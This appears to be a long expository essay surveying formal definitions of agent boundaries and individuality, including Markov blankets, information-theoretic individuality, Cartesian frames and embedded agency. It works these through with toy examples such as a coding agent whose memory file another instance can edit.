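Exfiltration = Aggₜ I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

I(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Aggₜ combines the values over time, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) uses a person as an example. Light affects the brain through the eyes, so it does not count as infiltration. A virus that gets in regardless of what the person does is a leak, and so are brain waves that escape into the surroundings.

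If infiltration is zero, the boundary is sufficient for predicting the next step, because nothing in E improves the forecast of the next action once the internal state (V and A) and the input (P) are known. Zero infiltration is slightly stricter than sufficiency because it also requires that E not improve the forecast of the next internal state. Critch similarly concludes that a rule using only V, A and P can describe the system's decisions perfectly only when infiltration is zero.

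In the comments on Critch's post, Scott Garrabrant, who works on related theories of agency, doubts that boundaries divide into active and passive parts, because some features seem to be under the control of both sides or of neither. Critch suggests assigning each feature to the side with more control over it, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

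### A memory file that someone else can edit

Within a single model call, the coding agent's Markov blanket is simple. Given its weights and context, nothing earlier, including who wrote the notes, helps further in predicting its output.

Now suppose the agent runs once a day, and another instance of the same model can edit its memory file overnight. An observer forecasts a deletion just before the day's run loads the file. The observer knows the weights, the scaffold and yesterday's context, which contains the notes as they stood yesterday. The other instance can still affect the deletion along this path:

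other instance → current memory file → today's context → deletion

Suppose that on 10% of nights the other instance changes whether the disk-space note is there, adding it if it is missing and removing it if it is present. If yesterday's notes didn't include it, the probability of a deletion today is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

If they did include it, the probability is 27.2%. The average uncertainty is 0.56 bits, compared with 0.51 for someone who can read the current file, so the old blanket leaks about 0.05 bits per run. If the other instance changed the note on half of all nights, yesterday's copy would not help with prediction, and the leak would rise to 0.12 bits, the full amount by which reading the current file reduces uncertainty.

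To restore the blanket, the observer has to include the file's contents when the run starts. The observer then doesn't need to know anything about the other instance to forecast today's run.

In Critch's scheme, the file belongs in the passive boundary. If it were part of the viscera, the other instance would be changing the inside directly, which counts as infiltration. If it were part of the environment, the scaffold would be loading information straight from the environment into the context, which also counts as infiltration. As part of the passive boundary, the file can change under outside influence, and the agent can write to it through its actions. It isn't a problem here that both sides write to the file, because Critch's measure only predicts forward from the current state.

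A leak in Critch's sense can be much larger than the loss to a forecaster, because his measure counts all the information that reaches the inside. Yesterday's copy leaves H(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the note is there, and today's context removes that uncertainty. The infiltration is therefore at least 0.47 bits, although only 0.05 bits of it help to predict a deletion.

The measured leak also depends on which histories the records cover. If nobody has ever edited the file, it never varies, so measured infiltration is zero even when the file is outside the boundary. A later edit could still change what the agent does, and only an intervention on the file would reveal this in advance.

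### Finding blankets in data

In all these examples, someone has already chosen the variables. Finding an agent in raw recordings is harder, especially if it moves. Friston thought that a candle flame couldn't have a blanket, because its molecules are always changing. A grasshopper that jumps left or right depending on what it sees poses a related problem, since no fixed region contains the grasshopper and nothing else. Commenters on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggest using variables that travel with the animal, such as its hunger and the light around it. But finding those variables is much of the original problem.

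Beck and Ramstead's algorithm allows a boundary to move by labelling each observed element, at each moment, as inside, boundary or environment. An element can't switch directly between inside and environment. Three sets of summary variables, one for each label, describe how the system evolves, and the inside and environment variables never influence each other directly. The algorithm alternates between updating the labels and updating the summary variables until both settle. Even a single point in a fluid has a Markov blanket, so many labellings are possible, and Beck and Ramstead favour the one that gives the simplest account of the whole system.

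They tried this on four simulations, including Newton's cradle (a row of five hanging balls that pass on each other's momentum) and a burning fuse. In the cradle, an older method with a fixed blanket always picked out the middle ball as the object. Their algorithm most often labelled whichever balls were swinging as the object, and the balls in the middle of a collision as the boundary. Second most often, it labelled the stationary balls as the boundary between a left-hand and a right-hand group. On the fuse, it usually labelled the flame as the object, with a boundary at the front and back of the burning zone, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. Some runs labelled the burnt part as the object instead, but those fitted the data less well.

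The third test was the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic path that circles two centres in turn. The algorithm labelled the path as "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. In a fourth test, a simulation where particles organise themselves into something like a cell, it found five objects: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It gave the membrane a new label when the membrane developed rotating arms. The algorithm might likewise label a learning agent as a new object if the agent's behaviour changed enough, even if an engineer could trace it continuously from the old one.

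These results mostly match what a person would pick out, which was one of Beck and Ramstead's aims. They also argue that a good label makes future observations less surprising. So far, though, their algorithm is better at describing where a boundary was than at forecasting what the object will do, and they concede that it "cannot be relied upon for prediction". It treats anything non-linear as noise, and without new data its labels soon drift toward equal probabilities.

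Unsupervised agent discovery, a simpler method from 2025, looks for several agents in unlabelled recordings. It selects variables that are active enough to study, groups them by how much information they share, and tests whether each group satisfies

P(I′, E′ | I, S, A) = P(I′ | I, S, A) P(E′ | I, S, A)

I, E, S and A are the group's internal, external, sensory and active variables, and a prime marks the next time step. The test allows a small leak, since real boundaries are never perfect. If the groups fail, the program tries again with fewer groups. Once they pass, it sorts each group's variables into sensory, active and internal ones.

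The developer ran the program on simulated agents, which were simple controllers sharing an environment. Variables that rarely changed were hard to classify, so the developer altered the controllers to avoid them, and the program could then sort the variables usefully. The program merged agents that interacted or shared resources, as well as agents that did exactly the same thing, such as separate solar panels responding identically to the sun. Similar problems seem likely with coding agents, because a main agent and its sub-agent exchange text, identical copies may behave identically when given the same inputs, and a memory file may go weeks without an edit.

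The same project proposes a test for which internal variables act as memory. For an internal variable m and a delay of k steps, it computes

Δₘ(k) = I(mₜ₋ₖ ; Iₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ, Iₜ∖{m})

This test measures how much an old value of m improves a forecast of the next internal state that already uses the current blanket and every other internal variable. A note that the agent saved last week and will load today should score well. But a variable can also score well just because it changes slowly, whether or not the system uses it as memory. The developer hasn't yet added the test to the program, so there are no results.

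### Why a rock has a blanket too

One objection to *understanding agency through markov blankets* was that a rock also has a clear boundary, which usually lasts longer than an animal's. A commenter replied that a hammer blow destroys the rock's boundary, while an injured person may survive because people act to keep themselves going. The hammer is a poor test, since plenty of rocks would survive a blow that killed a person. The point about acting is better, but it adds a condition that isn't in the definition of a blanket. That definition is symmetric, so the equation still holds if we swap the labels "inside" and "outside". It contains nothing about goals or about whether the inside does anything.

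Friston and Critch also add such a condition when they use blankets to describe living things. Friston contrasts a petrified stone, which hardly varies, with organisms, which move through many states but keep returning to a limited range of them. Critch requires the inside and boundary to carry out a decision-making process that maintains the boundary. Meeting either condition doesn't show that a system has goals of its own. In his lecture *First-principles definitions of agents*, Baltieri (2023) classes the free energy principle among methods that treat a system as if it were an agent because this helps to predict it. He notes that such methods can't distinguish real agents from "as-if" ones.

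A rock's Markov blanket works well for forecasting. Someone who knows the rock's shape, mass and motion, and the forces on its surface, can predict where it will roll without knowing what produced those forces.

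## Individuals as regions that carry information forward

Rocks and animals both have Markov blankets, so a blanket alone isn't enough to identify what a biologist would call an individual. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) instead define an individual by its persistence, as a grouping of variables that carries information from its own past into its future. They wanted a definition that could cover ant colonies, viruses and even cultural systems, which have no cell membrane to mark their edges.

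### What the past tells about the future

Critch's measures of leaks use conditional mutual information. Plain mutual information is the same quantity without a third variable that is already known:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The 0.12 bits by which the disk-space note improves a forecast of deletions are the mutual information between the two.

Krakauer and colleagues divide the world into a system, S, and its environment, E, and ask how well the two together predict the system's next state, S′. A standard identity called the chain rule splits this total in two ways:

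I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

The upper equation credits the system with everything that its own state predicts, and the environment only with what remains. The lower equation credits the environment first. The terms give three measures:

- Organismal individuality, I(S′; S), is how much the system's state reveals about its next state. Krakauer and colleagues associate it with complex organisms, which hold information of their own and have also taken in information about their surroundings by adapting or learning.
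- Colonial individuality, I(S′; S | E), is how much the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment. It suits microbes that keep going through constant interaction with their surroundings.
- Environmental determination, I(S′; E | S), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system. It is high when the surroundings impose the structure, as when a temperature gradient produces a vortex in a fluid.

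If environmental determination is zero, the system is informationally closed. Its surroundings may still affect it, but those effects are predictable from its own state. Informational closure is stricter than sufficiency for prediction, which lets the forecaster see the current input. A coding agent isn't informationally closed if its user types things that can't be predicted from the agent's state.

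### When two reasonable measures disagree

Suppose S and E are independent fair coins that show 0 or 1, and S′ = S XOR E, so S′ is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only S learns nothing about S′, because E is equally likely to match S or differ from it. Organismal individuality, I(S′; S), is therefore 0. Someone who already knows E can work out S′ from S, so colonial individuality, I(S′; S | E), is 1 bit. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, mentions XOR as the standard example of a system and environment that are predictive only together.

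Encryption with a one-time key works this way. If a developer encrypts an agent's notes and keeps the key on another machine, an observer who has only the file can learn nothing about what the notes contain, but an observer who also has the key can read them in full.

XOR is one of four simple rules that each isolate a different kind of information:

| Rule, with fair coins | Where the information is | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental determination |
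|---|---|---|---|---|
| S′ = S XOR E | Only in S and E together | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S′ = S, with E unrelated | Only in the system | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S′ = S, with E an exact copy of S | In both | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S′ = E, with S unrelated | Only in the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Real systems mix the four kinds, and researchers still dispute how to measure the amount of each. In a simulation of two connected units, Krakauer and colleagues strengthened an XOR-like influence that depended on both units at once. Organismal individuality then decreased, except where the system also depended strongly on its own previous state.

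A forecaster can choose between the measures based on what they already observe. I(S′; S) measures how much observing the system helps predict its next state when the forecaster can see nothing else, while I(S′; S | E) measures how much it helps when they are already observing the system's environment.

### Deciding where to stop

Organismal and colonial individuality never fall when we move variables from the environment into the system. The 2014 version suggests expanding the system until its prediction of its own future stops improving. This rule would treat two unrelated coins that each keep showing the same face as one individual, because each scores 1 bit alone and the pair scores 2. The 2020 version states that the measures can't locate a precise boundary without some penalty on size, but doesn't specify the penalty.

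Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, had to choose such a penalty for size when they applied organismal individuality to a simulated ecosystem. They sampled 10,000 groups of species at each group size and adjusted the scores for size. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species. Near the mutation rate at which stable populations disappear, single species scored highest. The simulation contains no explicit group-level interactions, so the grouping emerged from the dynamics, but which group size scores highest depends partly on how the researchers adjusted for size.

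### Patterns instead of fixed variables

Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that an individual can't be a set of variables. A glider in the Game of Life soon occupies none of the squares it started on. Listing different squares for different times doesn't solve this, because the list would be the same in every run, while a glider may take a different path in another run or never appear. Biehl therefore looks for patterns, which specify variables and their values and can extend across space and time.

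His test is that every part of a pattern should make the rest more probable. Half a soap bubble hardly ever exists without the other half, but a monkey's leg does little to raise the chance of finding a piece of tree trunk. For a pattern x, Biehl computes

ι(x) = min log₂ [ P(x) / (P(x₁) × P(x₂) × …) ]

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the parts, and the minimum is over every way of dividing x into two or more parts. The pattern counts as an entity if ι(x) is above zero.

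One of his examples has two cells that start black or white at random, independently of each other, and never change. The top cell has probability 1/2 of being black at step 1, at step 2, and at both steps, so ι = log₂(0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)) = 1 bit. The probability that both cells are black at step 1 is 1/4, which is the product of their separate probabilities, so ι = 0. The test correctly counts one cell over time as an entity, but not the two cells together.

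It also accepts "the top cell is black at steps 1 and 3", an entity that skips step 2. Biehl found this counterintuitive and suspected that the small size of the example might be the cause. His entities can also overlap, so it is unclear which one a given event belongs to.

The calculation quickly becomes impossible. Two cells over three steps give six variables, which can be divided into groups in 203 ways. For a seven-by-seven Game of Life grid over three steps, a straightforward calculation needs a probability for each of 2¹⁴⁷ (about 10⁴⁴) combinations of values.

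### The problem of copies

Suppose Biehl's two cells always start with the same colour. "Both cells are black at step 1" now has probability 1/2, as does each of its parts, so ι rises to 1 bit. The two cells count as one entity, although neither affects the other. Colonial individuality has a related problem, because a system's score falls to zero when the environment contains an exact copy of the system, as in the third row of the table.

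Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, starts with the problem of telling exact copies apart. Measuring their contents can't distinguish them, because the contents are identical. But disturbing one copy need not affect the other, so Doubrovinski tells them apart by intervening on one region and seeing where the change spreads.

The definitions use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. They apply to deterministic systems made of cells. They compare a region at one time with a region at the same time or later, and each has a threshold of k bits.

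- **Continuity.** A program of at most k bits can compute the region's new contents from its old contents, and another can do the reverse. This must hold at every step.
- **Transmission.** An experimenter replaces the region's contents and lets the system run. For at least three quarters of the possible replacements, a program of at most k bits can recover the replacement from the later region's contents. A program of at most k bits must also be able to find the later region from information about the start.
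- **Separation.** For at least three quarters of the possible replacements, the later region's contents carry at most k bits of information about what the experimenter put in.

A lineage is a sequence of regions with both continuity and transmission. Only the change at each step is limited, so a lineage can survive the gradual replacement of all its contents. Two lineages belong to the same individual at a given time if a disturbance to one is transmitted to the other at that time or later, directly or through other lineages.

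A larger threshold k makes it easier for a sequence of regions to count as a lineage and for two regions to count as separated. If a split into two individuals appears only for a narrow range of k, it may reflect the choice of threshold more than the system. Doubrovinski calls the width of this range the split's persistence and treats it as the degree of individuality.

Doubrovinski proves that watching alone isn't enough. Two systems could each display the same two motionless copies forever. In one, nothing ever passes between cells, while in the other, every cell has a second slot, normally empty, whose contents move one cell to the right at each step. The systems look identical until someone writes a message into the second slots of the left-hand copy and it eventually reaches the right-hand copy.

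The definitions also need to measure how much information arrives, because where disturbances go doesn't determine whether a system has a lineage. In another pair of systems, disturbances reach exactly the same places, but one system passes them on intact and has a lineage, while the other reduces each cell to a single bit and has none.

### One parent, four individuals

Doubrovinski applies these definitions to a grid that follows the parity rule. At each step, a square turns on if an odd number of its four neighbours are on, and turns off otherwise. A single "on" square therefore turns off after one step, and its four neighbours turn on.

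Suppose a pattern lies inside a square region of side q and everything else is off. Four regions of the same size move up, down, left and right by one square per step, and the contents of each are always enough to reconstruct the parent pattern. Doubrovinski proves that the parent has split into four separated individuals by time q. Disturbances travel at most one square per step, so once the regions are far enough apart, a disturbance to one can never reach another. At every time step that is a power of two and at least q, each region also holds an exact copy of the parent. For example, an 8 × 8 parent has split into four separated individuals by step 8, and at that step each region holds an exact copy of it.

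The split holds for thresholds from a fixed constant up to almost q² bits, the most the parent's region can hold. The proof doesn't give the sizes of the constants, so for a small parent the range might be empty. An empty range wouldn't affect the separation, since the response in one region doesn't depend at all on what an experimenter does to another. Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions and proved the results under Doubrovinski's direction.

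The theorem tracks a region forward once someone has chosen it, but the parity rule gives no reason to choose one region over another. Doubrovinski also defines a test, called autonomy, for whether disturbances inside a region reach its descendant in full while disturbances just outside hardly reach it. The test is somewhat like a Markov blanket based on intervention. Under the parity rule, all regions of a given shape score the same, so the parent's square is no more autonomous than a random patch of the grid. A more informative example would need a membrane that repairs itself, and finding a rule that provably produces one is an open problem.

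### Applying the measures to a software agent

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but Doubrovinski shows that counting can replace it, up to constants, for transmission and separation. An experimenter groups the possible replacements by the response they produce. The later region has received everything if every replacement produces a different response, and nothing if they all produce the same one. Continuity and the requirement to find the later region still depend on Kolmogorov complexity. A compression program can give an upper limit for it, but can't show that no shorter description exists.

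The number of candidate boundaries is a harder problem. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. A computer could easily check the 254 divisions of the running example's eight parts, but fifty variables allow about 10¹⁵, and a language model has billions of weights. Anyone applying these measures to a software agent would have to start from a short list of components.

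Even with a short list, adding the weights to the system wouldn't raise its organismal individuality score, because they stay the same in every run and so have zero entropy. With any penalty on size, the best boundary would leave out the weights, although they shape everything the agent does. Including them would raise the score only if the records covered several models or someone deliberately changed the weights. Under Doubrovinski's definition, by contrast, a change to the weights would count as perfectly transmitted, because it would still be there later.

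A change to a log file that nobody ever reads would have the same effect. These measures concern how well a system predicts or preserves its own state, while a forecaster wants to know the system's next action. If the memory file never changes between runs, knowing whether it contains the disk-space note gives 1 bit of information about the next day's file but only 0.12 bits about a deletion. Adding a random 64-bit serial number to the file would add 64 bits to its organismal individuality without improving the forecast of a deletion. To adapt the measure for forecasting, we would replace S′ with the next action, A, and compute I(A; S | X), where X is the current input.

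Where the individual's boundary falls also depends on the length of a step. Most of the coding agent's context carries over from one model call to the next, so the context would be a large part of the individual at that scale. Only the memory file carries over from one day's run to the next. Krakauer and colleagues warn that the choice of time scale is critical and that researchers can seldom know the right one in advance.

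Estimating the measures also takes a lot of data. In *Community First Theory*, Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026) tracked 105 cells of the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena* at ten frames per second. They reduced each cell's state to one number based on its speed, and its environment to the average of that number for the other cells. They then calculated organismal individuality minus colonial individuality and compared this difference with its values after shuffling the environment's data. They call a cell "information-closed" if the difference is indistinguishable from chance even though the cell's movement is related to that of the others. For Krakauer and colleagues, closure means that the other cells add nothing to a forecast that already uses the cell's own state. If a cell is closed in this sense but the others' movement is still related to its next state, the difference is above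 zero, and Ikegami and colleagues' method would tend to class the cell as coupled to the others instead of closed.

A software agent is easier to experiment on than a cell, because developers can copy its files, change one note and run both versions. But Doubrovinski's definitions assume a deterministic system, and language models usually generate words by random sampling. An experimenter would have to hold the random draws fixed, or repeat each test many times and compare how often each outcome occurs.

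Suppose two coding agents work on separate machines, and an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to put the disk-space note in the first agent's memory file. If the second agent has its own file, and half of such files contain the note, it deletes old files in 16% of its runs however the coin lands. The coin toss then gives 0 bits of information about the second agent's deletions. If both agents read the same file, the second agent deletes old files in 30% of its runs with the note and 2% without it, so the coin toss gives 0.12 bits.

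Ordinary records might not reveal the difference. If a programmer always gives both machines the same notes, the first agent's file provides 0.12 bits of information about the second agent's deletions even when the files are separate. A forecaster can use this correlation as long as the programmer keeps the files the same, but it will fail once someone edits only one of them.

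## Cartesian frames and agents inside their environment

The standard picture of agency treats an agent like someone playing a video game. The game affects the player only through the screen, and the player affects the game only through the controller. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this player Alexei. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, predict where different sequences of presses would lead, and choose the best one. He doesn't have to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game.

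The mathematical ideal of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could produce. An environment whose program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI drops the environments that don't fit what it has observed, then takes the action with the highest expected reward across the rest. No computer can run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI itself.

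### Agents made of the same stuff as the world

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. The world need not affect her through fixed channels. She is smaller than the world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else, so other things can alter her and she can alter herself.

A coding agent is more like Emmy than Alexei because another instance can edit its memory file, its developer can copy it, and other programs can try to predict it. Copies make it unclear what an agent controls. Demski and Garrabrant note that if two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, whether one of them should act as if it controls both depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself".

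Self-knowledge creates another difficulty. Suppose Emmy can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. She could compare the bills by asking what she can expect to get given each action. But if she already knows that she won't take the ten, the formula for conditional probability breaks down:

P(outcome | takes 10) = P(outcome and takes 10) / P(takes 10) = 0/0

Using proofs instead of probabilities can make things worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that knows its own code and looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5 I get x, and if I take 10 I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and the ten otherwise. Given enough time to search, it finds such a proof and takes the five.

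The problem is the statement "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0". If the program found a proof of this, it would take the 5. The statement would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Löb's theorem says that if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. The program therefore finds the proof and takes the 5 instead of the 10.

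A forecaster who knows the code can predict the choice by following the same argument. The argument is wrong only about what would have happened if the program had taken the ten.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, keeps the split between agent and environment but treats it as one of many ways to carve up the same world. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair:

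· : A × E → W

We can draw this as a matrix with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each of the environment's, and a world in each cell. Any fact about the world corresponds to the set S of worlds in which it is true. The matrix then determines what the agent can do about that fact:

- **Ensure.** The agent can ensure S if at least one row lies entirely inside S.
- **Prevent.** It can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside S.
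- **Control.** It controls S if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- **Observe.** It can observe S if, for any two of its options, it has an option that gives the same result as one of them whenever S comes true and the same result as the other whenever S doesn't.

Suppose an agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and the weather is either rainy or dry. If the agent has to choose without looking outside, it controls whether it carries the umbrella but can't observe the rain, because it has no option like "carry the umbrella only if it rains". If we add that option and "carry the umbrella only if it's dry", the agent can observe the rain and also control whether its umbrella matches the weather.

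An agent can't both control and observe the same fact if the environment has at least one option. If the agent can observe a fact S, each column lies entirely inside or outside S, so the agent's choice makes no difference to whether S is true. In this sense, a powerless bystander therefore observes everything, and an all-powerful agent observes nothing.

The definition of control is also strict. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* extends the umbrella example with a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent then controls nothing, because none of its choices can guarantee that it ever holds an umbrella. A coding agent whose server might fail before the run starts also controls nothing, unless the forecaster deletes the column for that case.

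Frames can also describe agents within agents. A subagent's choice helps determine which option a larger agent takes. Formally, this requires another frame whose "worlds" are the larger agent's options. The subagent picks the row in that frame, and whatever else influences the larger agent picks the column. If an agent commits to avoiding some of its options, it becomes an additive subagent, with fewer rows and the same columns. One member of a team is a multiplicative subagent, and the other members become part of its environment. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can get from an agent to any of its subagents by making a commitment and then moving part of the agent into the environment.

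### A calculator outside and inside the agent

Suppose a language model has to report the sum of 17 and 25, which is 42. Its calculator either works and shows 42, or forgets to carry the one and shows 32. The model can report whatever the calculator shows or give no answer. With the calculator in the environment, the frame is:

| | Calculator shows 42 | Calculator shows 32 |
|---|---|---|
| **Report the result** | Reports 42 | Reports 32 |
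| **Give no answer** | No answer | No answer |

Neither row contains only "reports 42", so the model can't ensure a correct answer. It can ensure that it answers or that it doesn't, so it controls whether it answers. It can prevent a wrong answer only by staying silent.

Now we move the calculator into the agent, an operation that Garrabrant and colleagues call internalizing. Each option becomes a pair, with one part for the model and one for the calculator, and the environment has only one option left:

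| | The only environment |
|---|---|
| **Report the result, calculator shows 42** | Reports 42 |
| **Report the result, calculator shows 32** | Reports 32 |
| **Give no answer, calculator shows 42** | No answer |
| **Give no answer, calculator shows 32** | No answer |

The last two rows have the same result, so the theory counts them as one option. Each world now has a row to itself, so the combined agent can ensure a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer. The model alone controlled two sets of worlds, "some answer" and "no answer". The combined agent controls six, every set except the empty set and the set of all three worlds.

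Moving the calculator inside the agent doesn't make it more reliable. The combined agent can ensure a correct answer only because the theory assumes that an agent can freely choose any row, but nothing in the system can choose whether the calculator works. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent can't change arbitrarily is part of the environment, so the calculator would stay outside. Moving it inside would make more sense if the model could repair or replace it.

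A real improvement adds a row to the original frame. If the model can do the sum itself, it has an option that leads to "reports 42" in both columns, so it can ensure a correct answer even with the calculator still counted as part of the environment.

### What a frame leaves out of a forecast

A frame helps a forecaster rule out some outcomes. If the developer forbids the model to stay silent, the second row disappears, and the forecaster knows that the model will report 42 or 32, but the frame doesn't give the probability of either report. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* states that the theory concerns what an agent could do, not what it does or should do. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities over environments to future work.

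To get a forecast, we have to supply the probabilities ourselves. Suppose the calculator works 99% of the time, and the model reports the result 90% of the time whether the calculator works or not. The model gives the correct answer with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1%, a wrong answer with probability 0.9%, and no answer with probability 10%. These probabilities are the same in both frames. To predict which number the model will report, a forecaster has to know what the calculator shows, but can treat the display as either part of the agent's state or an input to the agent.

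The lists of what an agent can ensure, control and observe can also miss important changes. Suppose the model gains the option of a rough check, in which it rounds 17 up to 20, estimates the sum as 45, and reports the calculator's result only if it is within five of 45. Otherwise it gives no answer. The new row contains "reports 42" and "no answer". The model could already prevent a wrong answer by staying silent, and the new row adds nothing to the lists. But if the model always uses this option, it answers correctly 99% of the time and never gives a wrong answer.

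Unlike Abel and colleagues' reference frames, Cartesian frames have exact rules for converting one description into another when the agent's boundary moves. But Cartesian frames don't indicate which boundary a forecaster should start with.

### Agents that the environment computes

A Cartesian frame still separates the agent's options from the environment's. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this separation in two steps. The first is to store the agent's code and memory in the environment. At each step, the agent's current program proposes its successor, and the environment returns the program that actually runs next, which may differ from the proposed one. Similarly, the coding agent may write its notes in the evening and a programmer may edit them overnight.

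When the environment contains the agent's code, no agent that learns from rewards can match every other agent's long-run performance in every environment. For any agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

Next, Orseau and Ring have the environment run the agent's program too, so the agent can't use more computing power than its world provides. They write πₜ for the agent's program at step t and define the value of a history of programs as

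V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where the sum runs over every possible πₜ. Here ρ is a probability model of the whole world, u scores histories, and γₜ sets how much step t counts. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value, among programs of at most a chosen length. Actions and observations no longer appear in the formula.

The definition assumes that someone supplies ρ, u, γ and the length limit. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ, which in practice is the universe we live in. The length limit applies only to the starting program. They write that after the first step, the boundary between agent and environment may quickly "blur or disappear", and πₜ may be just a window onto the part of the world that u evaluates. They imagine an agent in the Game of Life that scores 1 for each step its "heart", a certain pattern, survives.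 Gliders from outside may destroy the heart, so the agent has to avoid them, and the agent and its heart may drift away from the squares where they started.

Someone who knew ρ could forecast this world without deciding where the agent ends. But ρ resembles the joint models that Baltieri and colleagues describe, which have no separate input to vary. In Orseau and Ring's account, whoever writes the starting program makes the only real choice, though a forecaster can still ask what a different starting program would do.

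*New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on self-modifying agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naive agent of this kind can put off an important task forever because it can always conclude that a later version will do it.

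### Agents that predict themselves

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) doubt that Orseau and Ring's most extreme model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. They study a smaller change to AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts only its observations, while their "joint AIXI" predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence, as if the same laws produced both. Researchers had usually assumed this approach would fail, but hadn't proved it.

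Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictor can fail in a very simple environment, which repeats each action back to the agent as a 0 or a 1. For some sequences of actions, the total probability it gives to the correct observations shrinks toward zero as the sequence gets longer. With ordinary AIXI's predictor, that probability never falls below a fixed positive value.

The proof assumes that an adversary picks a sequence of actions that no computer program could generate. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so the theorem does not show how well it would behave.

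A partial fix is to rescale the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol, which can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs it considers may stop producing output. After rescaling them to add up to 1, its probability for the correct next observation approaches 1 in every deterministic environment that a program can compute, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think this probably doesn't extend to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

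*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose hypotheses cover their own behaviour, unlike Joint AIXI's. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that contains both the agent and its environment. Together, the weighted hypotheses give the agent a self-model, which predicts its next action from the history, and an environment model, which predicts what it will observe after a given action. The agent updates the weights after each observation and each of its own actions.

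An agent's own choice can therefore change what it expects others to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player who treats the other's choice as unrelated to its own does better by defecting. But if the player thinks the other will make the same choice with probability q, it expects 3q points from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%, which includes the case where the other player is an exact copy and q is 1.

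This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for. Causal decision theory judges an action only by its effects, so it recommends defecting even against a copy, because cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential version partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because it better matches how current AI models make predictions. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether an agent will cooperate just from knowing that it faces a copy of itself.

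Their main convergence theorem assumes a grain of truth, which means that the agent's starting beliefs give some positive weight to the true universe, including the agent itself. Under this assumption, the agent's predictions of its own actions and observations converge to the true probabilities, except in cases of probability zero. The world doesn't have to be stable, so it may contain other agents that are still learning.

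For agents that plan by comparing actions, Meulemans and colleagues also assume a grain of uncertainty, meaning that every possible history has a probability above zero. This prevents the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem. The agent can still be wrong about the bill it never takes, because the theorem guarantees accuracy only along the history that actually occurs.

When agents predict each other, it is hard to ensure a grain of truth, meaning that each agent's hypotheses include the other's actual behaviour. Suppose Alice's behaviour is missing from Bob's hypotheses. Adding it changes Bob's predictions and may change his behaviour. His new behaviour may then be missing from Alice's hypotheses, and adding it may change what Alice does. They need a set of hypotheses that already includes the behaviour of agents who reason with that set.

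Meulemans and colleagues prove that such sets exist. One construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves use it. The other uses a new predictor, the reflective universal inductor, which can make predictions about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Both constructions cover every computable universe, so they are ideals that no one could run as programs. Wyeth and Hutter call the need for unlimited computation a serious limitation of an earlier agent based on reflective oracles.

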